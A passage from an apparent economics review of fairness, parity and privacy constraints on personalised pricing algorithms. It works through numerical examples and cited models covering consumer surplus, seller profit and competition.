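If willingness to pay ranges from $0 to $10, the closest segments are 2 units apart and α is $0.50 per unit, the bound is 2/1.1, or about 1.82, so the seller keeps at least 55 per cent of its revenue. It keeps at least 75 per cent when α is $2.50, and all of it when α is $5, because the rule no longer restricts the seller.

Under the paper's definition, α = 0 is the strictest form of the rule, with one price for everyone. The bound is then 2, so the seller keeps at least half of its revenue. The paper's discussion contradicts this definition by describing α = 0 as having no fairness constraint.

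The bound assumes that every segment's revenue curve is concave (bends downwards) over the whole range from v_min to v_max. A concave revenue curve cannot fall to zero and then stay there, so every segment must contain some people who would pay almost v_max. This rules out markets in which a high price drives away a whole group.

The guarantee also disappears if willingness to pay takes only a few separate values. Das and colleagues argue this from a market with two segments, but their proof overlooks that the seller could keep at least half its revenue by charging everyone the best price for whichever segment earns more. The loss does become unlimited, though, as the number of segments grows. Suppose 1,000 people would pay $1, 100 would pay $10, ten would pay $100 and one would pay $1,000. A seller free to charge each group its own price earns $4,000, while the best single price earns $1,111.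 Adding 10,000 people who would pay 10 cents adds $1,000 to the first figure and almost nothing to the second.

The paper measures only revenue, and a small loss for the seller can accompany a large loss for consumers. In example A, a cap of $1 raises consumer surplus from $17,000 to $18,300 if the seller knows demand and charges $4.50 and $3.50. The clipping algorithm instead chooses a central price of $4.50 and allows prices within 50 cents of it. This leaves the adult price at $5 and raises the student price to $4, so consumer surplus falls to $14,500. Revenue is $33,000, only $500 below the maximum possible under the cap.

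The algorithm makes this choice because it treats the adults' revenue curve as a straight line. It therefore estimates that cutting the adult price to $4.50 would reduce revenue by $2,500, when the true loss is $250. Example A violates the bound's assumption because no student would pay more than $6, but the same result can occur when the assumption holds. If revenue from students fell in a straight line from its peak at $3 to zero at $10, consumer surplus would be about $19,000 without a rule, $21,400 under the seller's best response to the cap and $16,600 under the algorithm.

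### When the system must also estimate who is similar

A system can directly check how similar customers' features are. *Utility Fairness in Contextual Dynamic Pricing with Demand Learning* (Chen, Simchi-Levi and Wang, 2023) instead studies a rule that treats customers as similar if they value the product similarly before considering its price. The seller has to estimate these values, so it cannot be sure at first which prices the rule allows.

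When the seller knows demand, this rule may cost it little. With straight-line demand, the seller's loss is (1 − s)² times its loss under a uniform price. Here s is how steeply the rule lets prices rise with value, as a fraction of the slope the seller would choose. In the earlier example of eleven neighbourhoods along a road, the seller earns $180,400 with free pricing and $4,400 less with a uniform price. If the rule allows half the slope the seller would choose, the seller loses a quarter of that $4,400, or $1,100, while consumers gain about $2,800.

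Learning demand under the rule is harder. The algorithm that Chen and colleagues propose works as follows for a million customers:

1. It quotes the lowest or the highest permitted price, chosen at random, to the first 10,000 customers.
2. It estimates how features and price affect purchases.
3. It makes the limit slightly stricter than the rule requires, as a safety margin against errors in these estimates.
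4. It lets prices rise with estimated value as steeply as the stricter limit allows, which leaves only the general level of prices to choose.
5. It tries 100 possible levels, favouring those that have earned the most so far or that it has rarely tried.

With high probability, every set of prices the algorithm uses obeys the rule, but regret now grows in proportion to T^(2/3) instead of √T. This is partly because the safety margin and the revenue it costs per customer shrink in proportion to 1/√n, whereas an ordinary pricing error costs only about 1/n. Total regret is therefore roughly n + T/√n, which is smallest when n is about T^(2/3). For a million customers, again leaving out constants, regret is about 10,000 instead of 1,000.

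Chen and colleagues prove that no algorithm that reliably follows this rule can guarantee slower growth. Under the best permitted prices, customers who value the product more always pay more, in a fixed proportion, so the seller can't tell how much of the difference in their purchases comes from the customers' features and how much from the price. To find out, it has to quote prices that earn less.

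The rule in this model compares only the prices the system would quote at one moment. During the test phase, two identical customers who arrive a minute apart may face the lowest and the highest price. A law based on similarity would have to specify whether it permits such tests. The paper measures the seller's revenue, not what consumers gain or lose while the system learns.

### When buyers can misreport their group

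A cap on the price gap between two groups is easier to follow, as long as the seller knows who belongs to which group. Liu and Sun (2025), in *Fairness-aware Contextual Dynamic Pricing with Strategic Buyers*, consider buyers who can pretend to belong to the group with the lower price, for example by forging a student card. The paper also cites homeowners from a racial minority who asked friends from the majority to pose as the owners during a property valuation.

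In their model, pretending has a fixed cost, and buyers misreport if they believe the price gap is larger than that cost. If a false student card cost $1.50 in example A, the seller could not keep a $2 gap, because adults would buy the card and pay the student price. The seller's best option would be a gap just under $1.50, with prices of about $4.75 and $3.25. Consumer surplus would then be about $17,600 instead of $17,000, even without a legal limit.

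The seller in Liu and Sun's algorithm first quotes random prices that do not depend on the buyer's group, so buyers have no reason to misreport their group. It then estimates each group's demand and keeps the price gap between groups below the cost of misreporting. It also publishes past prices, which buyers can use to estimate the gap. If buyers learn the gap well enough, regret grows in proportion to √T, and no pricing policy can guarantee slower growth.

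A small gap does not help the seller if buyers don't know about it. If buyers in the high-price group cannot tell how small the gap is and always misreport, regret can grow in direct proportion to the number of buyers, so the seller keeps losing money however much it learns about demand.

Liu and Sun test the algorithm on a model fitted to 480,776 US mortgages from 2022. After matching borrowers on characteristics such as income and debt, they find that non-white borrowers paid interest rates 0.013 percentage points higher on average. In simulations with 10,000 borrowers, the lender's regret under the algorithm was on average 31 per cent lower than when borrowers did not learn the gap and always misreported. The paper does not calculate borrowers' surplus.

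### Fair estimates or fair prices?

In a 2026 paper, Elmachtoub and colleagues measure consumer surplus and compare two ways a seller can apply a fairness rule. The seller can estimate demand as accurately as possible and then restrict its prices, or it can restrict the demand estimates so that the prices that maximise predicted profit already obey the rule. A firm might prefer to restrict the estimates if its sales staff or pricing software set prices only to maximise profit.

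#### Equal prediction error

One common fairness rule in machine learning requires a model to be equally accurate for every group. If one group's purchases are harder to predict even with the best possible model, the only way to equalise the errors is to predict the other group's purchases less accurately.

The model can do this by overestimating or underestimating how sensitive the other group is to price. Suppose that group's true demand is 10 − p, as in the concert example. If the model estimates 10 − 1.1p, the seller charges $4.55 and consumer surplus rises from $12,500 to $14,900. If it estimates 10 − 0.9p, the seller charges $5.56 and consumer surplus falls to $9,900. The two estimates are equally far from the truth and satisfy the rule equally well.

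Standard software returns one of these solutions, regardless of its effect on prices. If each is equally likely, expected consumer surplus is $12,400, slightly lower than with the accurate model. Elmachtoub and colleagues prove that the expected effect is negative as long as the rule is not too strict.

#### Equal prices or equal sales

The two approaches can also produce the same price gap at different price levels. Suppose two groups each contain 10,000 people who would take the good for free, and demand at a price of p dollars is 10 − p thousand in the first group and 10 − (5/3)p thousand in the second. The table shows what happens if the rule caps the price gap at 1 dollar, with surplus and profit in thousands of dollars. The results assume that the seller charged both groups similar prices in the past and has enough data to estimate demand accurately.

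| Where the seller applies the rule | Prices | Consumer surplus | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 5 / 3 | 20.0 | 40.0 |
| When setting prices | 4.38 / 3.38 | 21.6 | 39.4 |
| When estimating demand | 4.21 / 3.21 | 23.2 | 39.3 |

When the seller restricts its estimates, it looks for the smallest distortion that brings the two groups' prices close enough together. Raising the first group's estimated price sensitivity by 0.1 lowers that group's price by 45 cents, while lowering the second group's by the same amount raises its price by only 19 cents. The seller therefore closes the gap mainly by cutting the first group's higher price.

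Elmachtoub and colleagues prove that a slight limit on the price gap always helps consumers more at the estimation stage if the groups are equally large and the average squared price in the data is the same for both. The result can reverse if the two groups' past prices differed a lot. In this example, it would reverse for a slight limit if the second group's past prices were less than about 46 per cent of the first group's. The data would then contain little information about the second group's price sensitivity, so the seller could distort its estimate of that sensitivity more and raise the low price more.

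If the rule instead limits the gap between the shares of each group that buy, consumers do better under the same conditions with the restriction at the pricing stage. When serving a customer costs something, a smaller share of the more price-sensitive group buys, even though that group already pays the lower price. To narrow the gap, the seller lowers that group's price further and raises the other group's.

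#### The vaccine case study

To try these rules on more realistic demand, Elmachtoub and colleagues used a Swedish survey that asked people whether they would buy a vaccine against tick-borne encephalitis, a brain infection, at a randomly chosen price. The 1,151 respondents in the study had never had the vaccine. The researchers divided them into those with incomes above and below 20,000 kronor and used 14 characteristics, such as age and past tick bites, to predict demand. They then simulated purchases from a logistic demand model and tested each rule on the fifth of respondents they had held back.

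The table shows percentage changes from pricing without a rule. "Partial" means going 40 per cent of the way to the strictest version of a rule. For the first three rules, this means removing 40 per cent of the gap.

| Rule | Where applied | Surplus, partial | Surplus, full | Profit, partial | Profit, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal prediction error | Estimation | −8.0 | −8.1 | 0.0 | −0.4 |
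| Equal average price | Estimation | +11.4 | +6.9 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| Equal average price | Pricing | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Equal share of buyers | Estimation | −42.6 | +11.3 | −10.9 | −6.9 |
| Equal share of buyers | Pricing | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| Maximum price | Estimation | +13.1 | +55.8 | −0.7 | −12.5 |
| Maximum price | Pricing | 0.0 | +32.5 | 0.0 | −5.2 |
| Minimum chance of buying | Estimation | +57.0 | +113.2 | −12.8 | −43.5 |
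| Minimum chance of buying | Pricing | +0.4 | +4.3 | −0.1 | −0.9 |

Closing the gap in average prices barely helps consumers if the seller keeps its best demand estimates. The 11.4 per cent gain from the estimation approach must therefore come mainly from other price changes that the distorted model causes. A regulator who checked only the price gap could miss this difference between the two approaches. A seller free to choose would restrict its prices rather than distort its estimates, because it then loses almost no profit.

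For equal shares of buyers, the paper concludes that restricting prices is strictly better than restricting estimates for profit, consumer surplus and total welfare. This holds for the partial versions tested but not for full equality, which raises consumer surplus by 11.3 per cent and total welfare by 1.3 per cent when imposed on estimates, and slightly lowers both when imposed on prices. The swing in consumer surplus from a loss of 42.6 per cent to a gain of 11.3 per cent also suggests that the effect of distorting a demand model is hard to predict.

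A maximum price limits prices directly, so its benefit to consumers is less surprising. It can even help the seller if estimation errors have led the seller to charge too much. In the town where the system charged $6.07 although $5 would have earned more, a maximum of $5.50 would raise both revenue and consumer surplus.

Restricting the estimates also makes compliance harder to guarantee than restricting the prices. In the vaccine study, applying the full price rule to the estimates made average prices equal for the respondents whose data trained the model, but not for those held back from training. Restricting the prices directly made average prices equal for both groups.

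### Privacy limits on the learning system

A pricing system that learns from each sale can also reveal information about its customers. *Privacy-Preserving Dynamic Personalized Pricing with Demand Learning* (Chen, Simchi-Levi and Wang, 2020) describes an outsider who orders a medicine just before and just after a particular person may have bought it. If the outsider's price rises slightly between the two orders, the person probably did buy the medicine.

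Their algorithm prevents this through differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one customer's data can affect the prices that others see. The algorithm adds random noise to its calculations and updates its demand model only occasionally. A smaller value of the parameter ε means stronger privacy protection. The seller still uses each customer's features to set that customer's price, so differential privacy is very different from a ban on using personal data.

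More privacy costs the seller more. In a simulation with a million customers and prices between 0 and 1, average regret per customer was 0.00006 without privacy protection, 0.0006 when ε was 1, and 0.0020 when ε was 0.2 (a smaller ε means more privacy).

Chen and colleagues also simulated consumer surplus, which rose as privacy weakened, with ε increasing from near zero to 1. They attribute this to a larger ε making the seller less able to discriminate, but by their own definition a larger ε means less noise and more accurate pricing. It seems more likely that the noise led to prices that were bad for both buyers and the seller, although the simulation does not test this. The surplus figures also leave out any value customers place on privacy itself.

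## Who gains when prices must be equal across protected groups?

A similarity constraint compares individual customers, while a group parity rule compares whole groups, such as women and men or Black and white borrowers. Simply forbidding the pricing system to use race or sex often changes little.

### Why a ban on using race or sex does little

A seller barred from using a protected trait can still use other features that correlate with it. Suppose women demand 10 − p thousand concert tickets at a price of p dollars, and men demand 6 − p thousand. A seller who could use sex would charge women $5 and men $3. If the law forbids this, the seller might use a past purchase that 80 per cent of women and 20 per cent of men have made. It would charge more to people who made the purchase, so women would face prices that average $0.72 higher than men's. A second feature with the same split, independent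 of the first within each sex, would widen the gap to $1.06. With enough such features, the gap approaches the full $2.

Prices can also differ between groups when the seller learns nothing from a customer's sex that it can't learn from other features. Suppose willingness to pay depends only on where customers live. It is spread evenly from $0 to $10 among people far from a competing shop and from $0 to $6 among people near one. The seller charges $5 to those far away and $3 to those nearby. If 80 per cent of women but only 20 per cent of men live far from a competitor, women face an average price of $4.60 and men $3.40, even though women and men in the same place face the same price.

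*Fairness, Welfare, and Equity in Personalized Pricing* (Kallus and Zhou, 2020) discusses real cases of this kind, including Staples and the test preparation company Princeton Review, which set prices by ZIP code. *Price Discrimination with Fairness Constraints* (Cohen, Elmachtoub and Lei, 2022) cites research showing that a test preparation company charged Asian Americans more than other customers after controlling for income.

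In law, disparate treatment means explicitly using race or sex, and disparate impact means a neutral practice that disadvantages one group. A group parity rule targets disparate impact. *Non-Discriminatory Personalized Pricing*, by Strack and Yang, gives the example of the US bank Wells Fargo. A federal regulator investigated differences in how often the bank gave female and Black loan applicants a discount of 0.25 to 0.75 percentage points on the rate that matched their credit risk.

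Such a rule must specify whose prices it compares. Cohen and colleagues distinguish a conditional version, which compares members of the two groups who have the same unprotected features, from an average version, which compares the groups as a whole. In the example with the competing shop, prices already satisfy the conditional version. The average version requires the seller to change its prices, and how it does so depends on whether it may take customers' sex into account to comply. The table shows both cases for 1,000 women and 1,000 men, with surplus and profit in dollars.

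| Rule | Price far from / near a competitor | Women's surplus | Men's surplus | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule, or a ban on using sex | 5 / 3 | 1,150 | 850 | 4,000 |
| Equal average prices, without using sex | 3.75 / 3.75 | 1,647 | 728 | 3,750 |
| Equal average prices, using sex | Women 4.25 / 2.55, men 5.75 / 3.45 | 1,521 | 614 | 3,910 |

The seller can equalise the average prices women and men pay without using sex only by charging everyone the same price. If it may use sex to set prices, it earns more by running two price lists, and a man far from a competitor pays $1.50 more than a woman next door. The seller then removes a disparate impact by introducing disparate treatment. In this example, women and men are both better off if the seller must equalise average prices without using sex.

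### Four kinds of parity

Equal prices do not give two groups equal access to a product, because a poorer group will buy less at the same price. *Fairness, Welfare, and Equity in Personalized Pricing* therefore treats equal access as a separate aim. Cohen and colleagues define four kinds of parity between two groups:

- **Price parity** means that both groups face the same price.
- **Demand parity** means that the same share of each group buys.
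- **Surplus parity** means that consumer surplus per member is the same, counting people who do not buy as zero.
- **No-purchase valuation parity** means that the people who do not buy would have paid the same amount on average in both groups.

The fourth kind concerns people who don't buy because the price is too high. If non-buyers in one group were willing to pay much more than non-buyers in the other, the first group has lost more by going without.

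No seller can satisfy all four kinds of parity unless average willingness to pay is the same in both groups. A group's average willingness to pay is the sum of three parts: the share who do not buy times their average valuation, the share who buy times the price, and surplus per member. If all four measures match across the groups, each part matches, so the averages must match too. Even two kinds of parity are usually incompatible. If willingness to pay is spread evenly from zero to a maximum that differs between the groups, only price parity and no-purchase valuation parity can hold together, because non-buyers' average valuation is then half the price. If both groups have exponential demand with different average valuations, no two kinds can hold together at a positive price.

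In example A, adults demand 10 − p thousand tickets and students demand 6 − p thousand. Suppose each ticket now costs the seller 2 dollars. The table shows the seller's best response to the strictest version of each rule, with surplus, profit and welfare in thousands of dollars.

| Rule | Prices (adults / students) | Adults' surplus | Students' surplus | Consumer surplus | Profit | Total welfare |
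|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 / 4 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Price parity | 5 / 5 | 12.5 | 0.5 | 13 | 18 | 31 |
| Demand parity | 6.18 / 3.71 | 7.3 | 2.6 | 9.9 | 19.9 | 29.8 |
| Surplus parity | 6.53 / 3.31 | 6.0 | 3.6 | 9.6 | 19.2 | 28.9 |
| No-purchase valuation parity | 5 / 5 | 12.5 | 0.5 | 13 | 18 | 31 |

Without a rule, 40 per cent of adults buy but only a third of students. To satisfy demand or surplus parity, the seller must widen the price gap, which worsens the misallocation of tickets. Cohen and colleagues prove that with straight-line demand, enforcing either rule to any degree lowers total welfare. Demand parity also always lowers total consumer surplus.

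These totals don't show that demand parity benefits students at the expense of adults, while price parity does the reverse. Demand parity costs adults about $690 and gives students about $630, so a regulator who ignored profit would favour it if they valued $1 for students more than about $1.10 for adults. Price parity gives adults $4,500 and costs students $1,500, so the same regulator would reject it only if they valued $1 for students more than $3 for adults.

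With two groups, price parity works like a cap on the price gap. When demand is a straight line, narrowing the gap slightly raises consumer surplus and total welfare, but narrowing it a lot can lead the seller to stop selling to the low-price group. Cohen and colleagues calculate how much of the original gap a rule can remove before this happens. The limit is about 94 per cent in example B, where tickets cost nothing to supply. It is only about a fifth in the paper's own illustration, where serving a customer costs 60 per cent of the most that anyone in the low-price group would pay.

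No-purchase valuation parity does not have this weakness when demand is a straight line. In example B, a seller that must charge one price chooses $5 and sells only to adults. Under the strict valuation rule, if the seller priced out every child, the average valuation among child non-buyers would be $2. The seller would then have to cut the adult price to $4 so that adult non-buyers also averaged $2. That would earn $24,000, while selling to both groups at $3.50 earns $24,500. The seller therefore charges $3.50, and consumer surplus is $21,250 instead of the $12,500 it would be at $5. However, nobody observes what non-buyers would have paid, so a regulator would have to estimate it.

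Cohen and colleagues also tested other demand curves by computer. With exponential and logistic demand, small moves towards parity had the same effects on total welfare as with linear demand, but larger moves towards no-purchase valuation parity did not always raise it. With a curve close to constant elasticity, demand parity could raise or lower total welfare. All of these results assume that the seller knows demand and applies the parity rule when it sets prices. In their vaccine study, Elmachtoub and colleagues found quite different effects when the seller applied the rule to its demand estimates instead.

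### When the seller knows what everyone would pay

Strack and Yang study the most powerful seller possible, one that knows each customer's willingness to pay, the cost of serving them and the group they belong to. Without a rule, the seller would charge each buyer their full willingness to pay, leaving consumers no surplus. The rule requires the seller to offer both groups the same distribution of prices among customers who cost the same to serve. If it quotes 12 dollars to a third of the women, it must also quote 12 dollars to a third of the men, but it may choose who is in each third.

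This freedom to choose lets the seller treat the rule as a matching problem. It pairs each customer in one group with a customer in the other and quotes both the same price. The best price for a pair is always one of the two amounts its members would pay. The lower one sells to both, and the higher one sells to one of them at a better price. If the higher-value group makes up a share s of customers, the two members of a pair would pay v_L and v_H, and each costs c to serve, the most the pair can earn is the largest of

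min(v_L, v_H) − c, s(v_H − c) and (1 − s)(v_L − c).

If the groups are the same size and the seller has no costs, it sells to both members unless one would pay more than twice as much as the other.

Suppose three customers in the lower-value group would pay 1, 4 and 7 dollars, and three in the higher-value group would pay 3, 8 and 12. Of the six ways to pair each customer in one group with a customer in the other, the most profitable is this one.

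| Lower-value customer would pay | Higher-value customer would pay | Price for both | Who buys | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | Higher-value customer only | 12 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | Both | 6 |
| 7 | 8 | 7 | Both | 14 |

Each group receives quotes of 3, 7 and 12 dollars, so the seller complies with the rule. It earns 32 dollars, compared with 35 without it. The customers willing to pay 4 and 8 dollars each pay a dollar less than that. The customer willing to pay 1 dollar no longer buys.

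The same pattern appears in the general solution. Not selling to someone with a very low willingness to pay costs the seller little, so it pairs that person with someone who would pay a lot and quotes both the high price. The first person doesn't buy, and the second buys but gets no surplus. Losing a sale in the middle of the range would cost too much, so there the seller pairs people who would pay similar amounts and charges the lower of the two, which leaves the other person a small surplus. In ordinary models of hidden information, the customers who value a product most keep the largest surplus. Here the seller has full information but may not use all of it, and the customers in the middle gain instead.

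Consumers usually gain little. Strack and Yang calculate an example with groups of equal size, no costs and exponentially distributed willingness to pay. Under the parity rule, the seller keeps at least 95 per cent of the surplus the market could produce, compared with less than 40 per cent under the best uniform price. For any distribution, the seller can keep more than half of the surplus.

Sometimes the rule gives consumers nothing. Suppose the lower-value customers would again pay 1, 4 and 7 dollars, the higher-value customers would pay 4, 7 and 12 dollars, and each costs 2 dollars to serve. The seller quotes 4, 7 and 12 dollars to both groups, so an auditor who compared the groups' prices would find them identical. In the lower-value group, the 12 dollar quote goes to the person who would pay only 1 dollar, whom the seller would never have served anyway. Everybody else pays the most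 they are willing to pay.

Strack and Yang show that either group can gain more from the rule, depending partly on the groups' sizes. As a group's share of the market grows, the seller fits its prices more closely to that group, so its members keep less of the benefit from buying. In an insurance example with equally large groups, which group gains more depends on whether the higher-value group values cover three or twelve times as much as the other on average. The lower-value group's gain is also less secure, because the seller can comply in several equally profitable ways. Strack and Yang choose one that could not be changed to help anyone without hurting someone else, but others leave the lower-value group with less, or even nothing.

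When Strack and Yang give the seller only a rough signal of what each customer would pay, the best pairing has the same form. But consumers then have some surplus even without a rule, so the rule is no longer certain to help them as a whole.

### Why a stricter rule hurts the lower-value group

In the pairing example, everyone in the higher-value group buys, compared with two thirds of the lower-value group. A regulator might object that equal quotes do little for people who cannot afford them, and require equal outcomes as well, meaning that the same share of each group must buy at each price. Then either both members of a pair must buy or neither can.

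The seller can no longer use a low-value customer to justify a high quote. Its best response is to pair customers from the two groups in order of what they would pay, lowest with lowest and highest with highest, and to charge each pair the most its lower-value member would pay. In the example, the paired customers would pay $1 and $3, $4 and $8, and $7 and $12, so the prices are $1, $4 and $7.

| Rule | Lower-value group's surplus | Higher-value group's surplus | Profit | Buyers |
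|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 35 | 6 |
| Same distribution of quoted prices | 1 | 1 | 32 | 5 |
| Same quotes and same purchases | 0 | 11 | 24 | 6 |
| One price for everybody (7 dollars) | 0 | 6 | 21 | 3 |

The customer priced out under the looser rule buys again under the stricter one, and total welfare rises from 34 to 35 dollars. But all the consumer surplus goes to the higher-value group, because members of the lower-value group set the price in every pair. Under the looser rule, the customer who would pay 4 dollars gained from being paired with someone who would pay only 3, which pairing in order rules out.

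A rule requiring equal surplus across groups would constrain such a seller even less. Perfect price discrimination leaves both groups with no surplus, so it fully satisfies the rule.

### When the groups differ in cost

Strack and Yang's rule compares only customers who cost the same to serve. Chen and Schwartz (2013) explain in *Monopoly Differential Pricing and Welfare* why a rule that ignores cost can harm consumers. The paper appeared in a journal in 2015 as *Differential pricing when costs differ*.

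In the earlier example, two groups have the same demand but the second costs more to serve. The seller charges them 5 and 7 dollars if it can set separate prices, and charges both 6 dollars if it can't. The average price is the same either way. Separate prices save the first group 1 dollar per ticket, and since it also buys more, it gains 4.5 thousand dollars. The second group pays 1 dollar more per ticket but buys fewer, which limits its loss to 3.5 thousand dollars. Consumers as a whole gain because they buy more where the price is low and less where it is high.

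Price differences that follow willingness to pay lack this advantage because they tend to raise the average price. In example A, adults pay 1 dollar more than the uniform price and students 1 dollar less, but adults buy three times as many tickets at the uniform price. Chen and Schwartz find that price differences based purely on cost raise consumer surplus as long as pass-through does not rise too quickly with cost, a condition that most textbook demand curves satisfy. The cost saving itself goes to the seller, and consumers gain only because the seller has to vary its prices to obtain it.

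Groups often differ in both cost and demand. For straight-line demand, Chen and Schwartz compare the gap in the groups' costs with the gap in their maximums, the most anyone in each group would pay. Suppose the group that costs more to serve also has the higher maximum, and both groups buy at a uniform price. Separate prices then raise consumer surplus if the gap in maximums is less than a third of the cost gap, and total welfare if it is less than three times the cost gap. For example, if the higher-cost group of borrowers costs a lender 3 dollars more per loan, an equal-price rule harms consumers as a whole when the maximums differ by less than 1 dollar and helps them when they differ by more. If the group that costs more has the lower maximum, separate prices help consumers only when the cost gap is larger than the gap in maximums.

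A pricing rule that ignores differences in cost can help a group in one market and hurt it in another. Since December 2012, a European Court of Justice ruling has prevented certain private insurance premiums and pension benefits in the European Union from differing by sex. Women live longer on average, so a yearly pension costs more to provide for them, but they are also safer drivers. Chen and Schwartz cite a newspaper report that in Britain, women then received larger pensions but paid more for car insurance, while men received smaller pensions and paid less for car insurance.

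The case for cost-based prices has exceptions. Such prices can leave consumers slightly worse off when demand is logistic and most people already buy. Chen and Schwartz give an example, with linear demand in one group and exponential demand in the other, in which separate prices lower total welfare at every cost gap for which both groups would buy at a uniform price. *Competitive differential pricing* (Chen, Li and Schwartz, 2021) finds that cost-based price differences are also generally, but not always, beneficial when several sellers compete.

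### Is the high-price group richer, or does it have fewer alternatives?

A group may be willing to pay more because it has more money or because it has nowhere else to buy. Either reason could apply to Strack and Yang's higher-value group, and the formulas are the same in both cases. But the reason determines whether price parity moves money towards disadvantaged people or away from them.

In lending, disadvantaged groups seem to pay more because they have fewer alternatives. Cohen and colleagues cite studies in which Black, Latino and female borrowers paid higher mortgage rates than others with the same risk, including at lenders that set rates by algorithm. They suggest that these borrowers may find it harder to search for another loan, live where there are few lenders, or not know what competitors charge, and that groups may differ in financial literacy. If so, price parity would help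 the disadvantaged group. Even the stricter rule on outcomes, which gives all the surplus to the higher-value group, could be reasonable.

For vaccines, medicines and college tuition, the group charged less is more likely to be the poorer one. Drug companies often charge less in poorer countries, and an equal-price rule would remove that discount. In the case studies of a vaccine and small loans in *Fairness, Welfare, and Equity in Personalized Pricing*, personalised prices increased take-up among people with low incomes. Demand parity suits such products better, although it can lower total consumer surplus. The stricter outcome rule would be a poor choice here because it would leave the poorer customers it is meant to protect with no surplus.

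A regulator cannot tell from sales data alone which case applies, because both wealth and a lack of alternatives make customers less sensitive to price. It would have to compare the groups' incomes and find out how many other sellers each group can realistically reach. Even then, the answer will not fit every member of a group. A group that pays more on average because it has poor access to lenders, for example, also has wealthy members. Where the cause is a lack of alternatives, the regulator could also make competitors' prices easier to find, which would lower the high price without giving the seller a reason to raise the low one.

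## Does competition between sellers change the answer?

A monopolist that is allowed to charge customers different prices never earns less than one that must charge everyone the same. Sellers with rivals can earn less when personalised pricing is allowed, because their competitors can also cut prices for selected customers. Consumers can therefore gain from personalised prices in markets where they would lose under a monopoly.

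### Two sellers on a line

*On the Strategic Choice of Spatial Price Policy* (Thisse and Vives, 1988) presents the best-known model. Two shops stand at the ends of a road of length 1 and sell a product that costs nothing to make. Travel costs t per unit of distance, so a customer at distance x from the first shop spends tx to reach it and t(1 − x) to reach the other. Everyone buys one unit from the shop where price plus travel is lower. Distance can also stand for taste, with t measuring how much customers dislike getting the product that suits them less.

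Suppose 1,000 customers live at even intervals along the road and t is $10. If each shop must charge all its customers the same price, both charge $10, the same as t, and each earns $5,000 from 500 customers. A shop that cut its price to $9 would win 50 customers from its rival, and one that raised its price to $11 would lose 50, but either would earn only $4,950.

Now suppose both shops can set prices by location. A customer a fifth of the way along the road spends $2 to reach the nearer shop and $8 to reach the other. The farther shop is willing to cut its price to zero, so the nearer one can charge at most the difference in travel costs, $6. For any customer on the first shop's half of the road, the price is t(1 − 2x). It falls from $10 next door to the shop to zero in the middle, and averages t/2, or $5. Nobody pays more than before, and everyone still uses the nearer shop. Consumers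 gain $5,000 in total, and the shops lose the same amount.

The next table shows why the shops price by location anyway. In the middle row, the first shop sets a single price before the second shop responds.

| How the shops set prices | First shop's profit | Second shop's profit | Customers' total spending on price and travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge one price | $5,000 | $5,000 | $12,500 |
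| First charges one price, second prices by location | $1,250 | $5,625 | $10,000 |
| Both price by location | $2,500 | $2,500 | $7,500 |

A shop earns more by pricing by location, whatever its rival does. But when both shops do this, each makes half the profit it would have made if neither had. Armstrong (2006) calls this a classic prisoner's dilemma in his survey *Price Discrimination*.

The dilemma depends partly on the order in which sellers set their prices. Iñaki Aguirre re-solved a version of the model in which a shop with one price and a shop with many choose their prices at the same time. In one variant, there is also an equilibrium in which both shops keep a single price, and both do better there. Sellers in such a market might never start personalising prices, in which case consumers would keep paying more than they would with personalised prices.

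### What if some customers would otherwise not buy?

The result is unusually favourable to consumers because customers on the road live at even intervals and all of them buy. *Personalized Pricing and Competition* (Rhodes and Zhou, 2024) relaxes both assumptions in a model with any number of sellers.

Suppose first that customers cluster around the midpoint of the road, with density rising linearly from zero at each end. Personalised prices stay the same, because they depend only on where each customer lives. The uniform price falls to $5, because a price cut now wins twice as many customers. The quarter of customers who live closest to the shops pay more under personalised pricing, but the average price still falls from $5 to $3.33. Rhodes and Zhou prove that personalised pricing always benefits consumers as a whole if everyone would buy at the uniform price and strong preferences for one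 seller are rarer than weak ones (formally, a log-concavity condition).

Customers with a strong preference for one product pay more, and they are not necessarily the richest. A wealthy customer who values two products highly and almost equally gets a low price, because either seller could easily win the sale.

Personalised prices can hurt consumers when some people would not buy at a uniform price. Suppose two sellers have no costs and face 1,000 customers, whose willingness to pay for each product averages $10, follows an exponential distribution and is independent across products. The uniform price is $10, and about 40 per cent of customers buy nothing. With personalised prices, everyone buys and the average price is still $10, but consumer surplus falls from about $6,700 to $5,000, while the sellers' combined profit rises from $6,000 to $10,000. The new buyers pay less than $10, because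 neither product is worth that much to them, so the other customers pay more than $10 on average.

Personalised pricing harms consumers when enough of them buy nothing, and the threshold depends on how tastes vary. In Rhodes and Zhou's simulations with two sellers, it is about 18 per cent of consumers for one bell-shaped distribution of tastes, 24 per cent for the normal and 29 per cent for the uniform. More sellers usually help, because more customers then find something worth buying. In the simulations with a cost of 2, consumers lose from personalised pricing when there are fewer than seven sellers under the first distribution, but only when there are fewer than three under the uniform.

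Production costs matter for the same reason. When costs rise, sellers competing for each customer individually pass on the whole increase, whereas sellers with a uniform price usually absorb part of it. When costs are very high, many customers also value only one product above its cost. For those customers, that product's seller is a monopolist and charges the most they would pay.

CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, cites these results in the debate over grocery pricing, arguing that the favourable case applies because nearly everyone buys groceries. That is true of food in general, but a household may go without a particular product when its price is too high, or have only one shop within reach. Either would weaken the argument. Rhodes and Zhou also assume that sellers know exactly what each customer would pay, so their thresholds are a better guide to the direction of the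 effect than to its size.

### When only some sellers have the data

A large platform may know far more about shoppers than the small retailers that compete with it. On the evenly populated road, customers are better off when one shop has data on them than when neither does, but best off when both do. If customers cluster around the middle as described above, they gain nothing when only one shop has the data. Price and travel together cost them an average of $8.33 each, the same as under uniform prices, compared with $6.67 when both shops have the data.

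Rhodes and Zhou find that consumers can do even worse than this. When costs are low and most people buy, consumers can get less surplus if only one seller has the data to personalise prices than if both or neither do. The seller with data uses targeted low prices to take customers who would prefer the other product, so more people end up with a product that suits them less. The imbalance also raises the sellers' combined profit. In such markets, consumers would gain if the seller with data had to share it or stop personalising prices. When costs are high, each seller is close to a monopolist, and consumers become steadily worse off as more sellers get data.

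### Customers who consider only one seller

Many people never look at a second seller, out of habit, loyalty or inattention. In *The Welfare Limits of Market Segmentation with Captive Consumers*, Tekdir (2026) calls these consumers captive and those who buy from the cheaper seller contested. Tekdir's model has two sellers with identical products and no costs.

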